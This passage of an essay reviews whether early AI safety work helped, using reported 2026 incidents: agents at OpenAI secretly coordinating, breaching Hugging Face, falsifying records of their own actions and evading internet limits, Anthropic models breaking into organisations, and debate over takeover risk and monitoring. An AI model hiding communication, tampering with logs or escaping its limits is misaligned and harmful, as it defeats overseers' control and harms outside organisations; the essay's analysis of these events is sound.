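If early work on AI safety did any harm, it was mostly through publicity. Claims that AI would soon be the most powerful technology in history could attract investors as easily as regulators. Technical work, such as a theorem about logical uncertainty, was unlikely to lead anyone to start a company.

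### Warnings in the summer of 2026

Hanson expected AI problems to become apparent early enough for people to deal with them. The events of 2026 are the best test of that prediction so far.

There were warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, by the company's own account, the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. According to Rogero, agents were using one of OpenAI's internal systems to pass messages and later gained control of it, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate, and soon afterwards they reached the internet. Cotra found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been in contact, and that 700 of them worked together on the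 attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Hanson was therefore right that small failures would come before large ones, but the people who saw them didn't deal with them properly. In Hanson's favor, the damage was limited, and engineers now have a real failure to study.

OpenAI had also made some preparations that it didn't use. A heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. If the claim about the guardrails is right, OpenAI could have caught this attack without more safety research, by using its existing safeguards inside the company as well as outside.

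Earlier preparation helped more after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Both organisations already had staff who knew how to read the records of AI agents. In 2025, METR and OpenAI had also tried out a way to spot cheating in a model's written reasoning, and monitoring that reasoning is now part of OpenAI's plan. This kind of general-purpose preparation is the easiest to defend because it didn't require anyone to predict this particular attack.

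The investigation was short and narrow, however. Cotra and her colleagues discovered only on the second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the two months in which the behaviour developed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it, work that could take weeks or months. A law passed in advance could have given investigators the access to do this without OpenAI's permission.

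In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. On 20 September, an agent got around the limits on its internet access during another training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

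The second escape shows that the August repairs were incomplete. But a company gave up a major product because of a test result, which many people had doubted would happen. Bostrom's case for pausing once a system exists depends on this willingness to let tests change a decision. The company could act on the result only because somebody had written the tests beforehand.

Governments had prepared less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave it as easily as Anthropic changed its own policy. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Creating a body after the event is better than nothing, but its staff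 will have to learn the subject while the companies continue to build AI.

People still disagree about what the attack meant, as Yudkowsky predicted they would. LeCun attributes it to badly designed sandboxes. Cotra thinks it was more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company, and she fears that later attacks may be too well hidden to serve as warnings. Her "halfway" is hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring it, and one reader objected that most routes from a hidden operation to control of the world wouldn't be open that soon. But OpenAI paused its training before this disagreement was resolved, which is closer to Grace's picture of how people respond to danger than to Yudkowsky's.

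### The decade nobody can rerun

None of this shows whether the world is safer than it would have been without the early researchers. Programmers would have noticed reward hacking as soon as AI agents started cheating on tasks, but nobody knows whether an organisation like METR would have existed to measure it. Researchers can measure the effect of training on human preferences by comparing a model trained that way with one that wasn't, but they can't measure what was gained by inventing the method in 2017 instead of, say, 2020.

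It is hard to judge the early work by comparing companies whose founders worried about safety with those whose founders didn't. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Two companies whose founders took the early warnings seriously have now admitted to break-ins by their own models. They may have had worse controls than their rivals, or more capable models, or they may have looked harder and been more willing to tell people. We can't tell which without knowing how many similar break-ins other companies have missed or kept to themselves.
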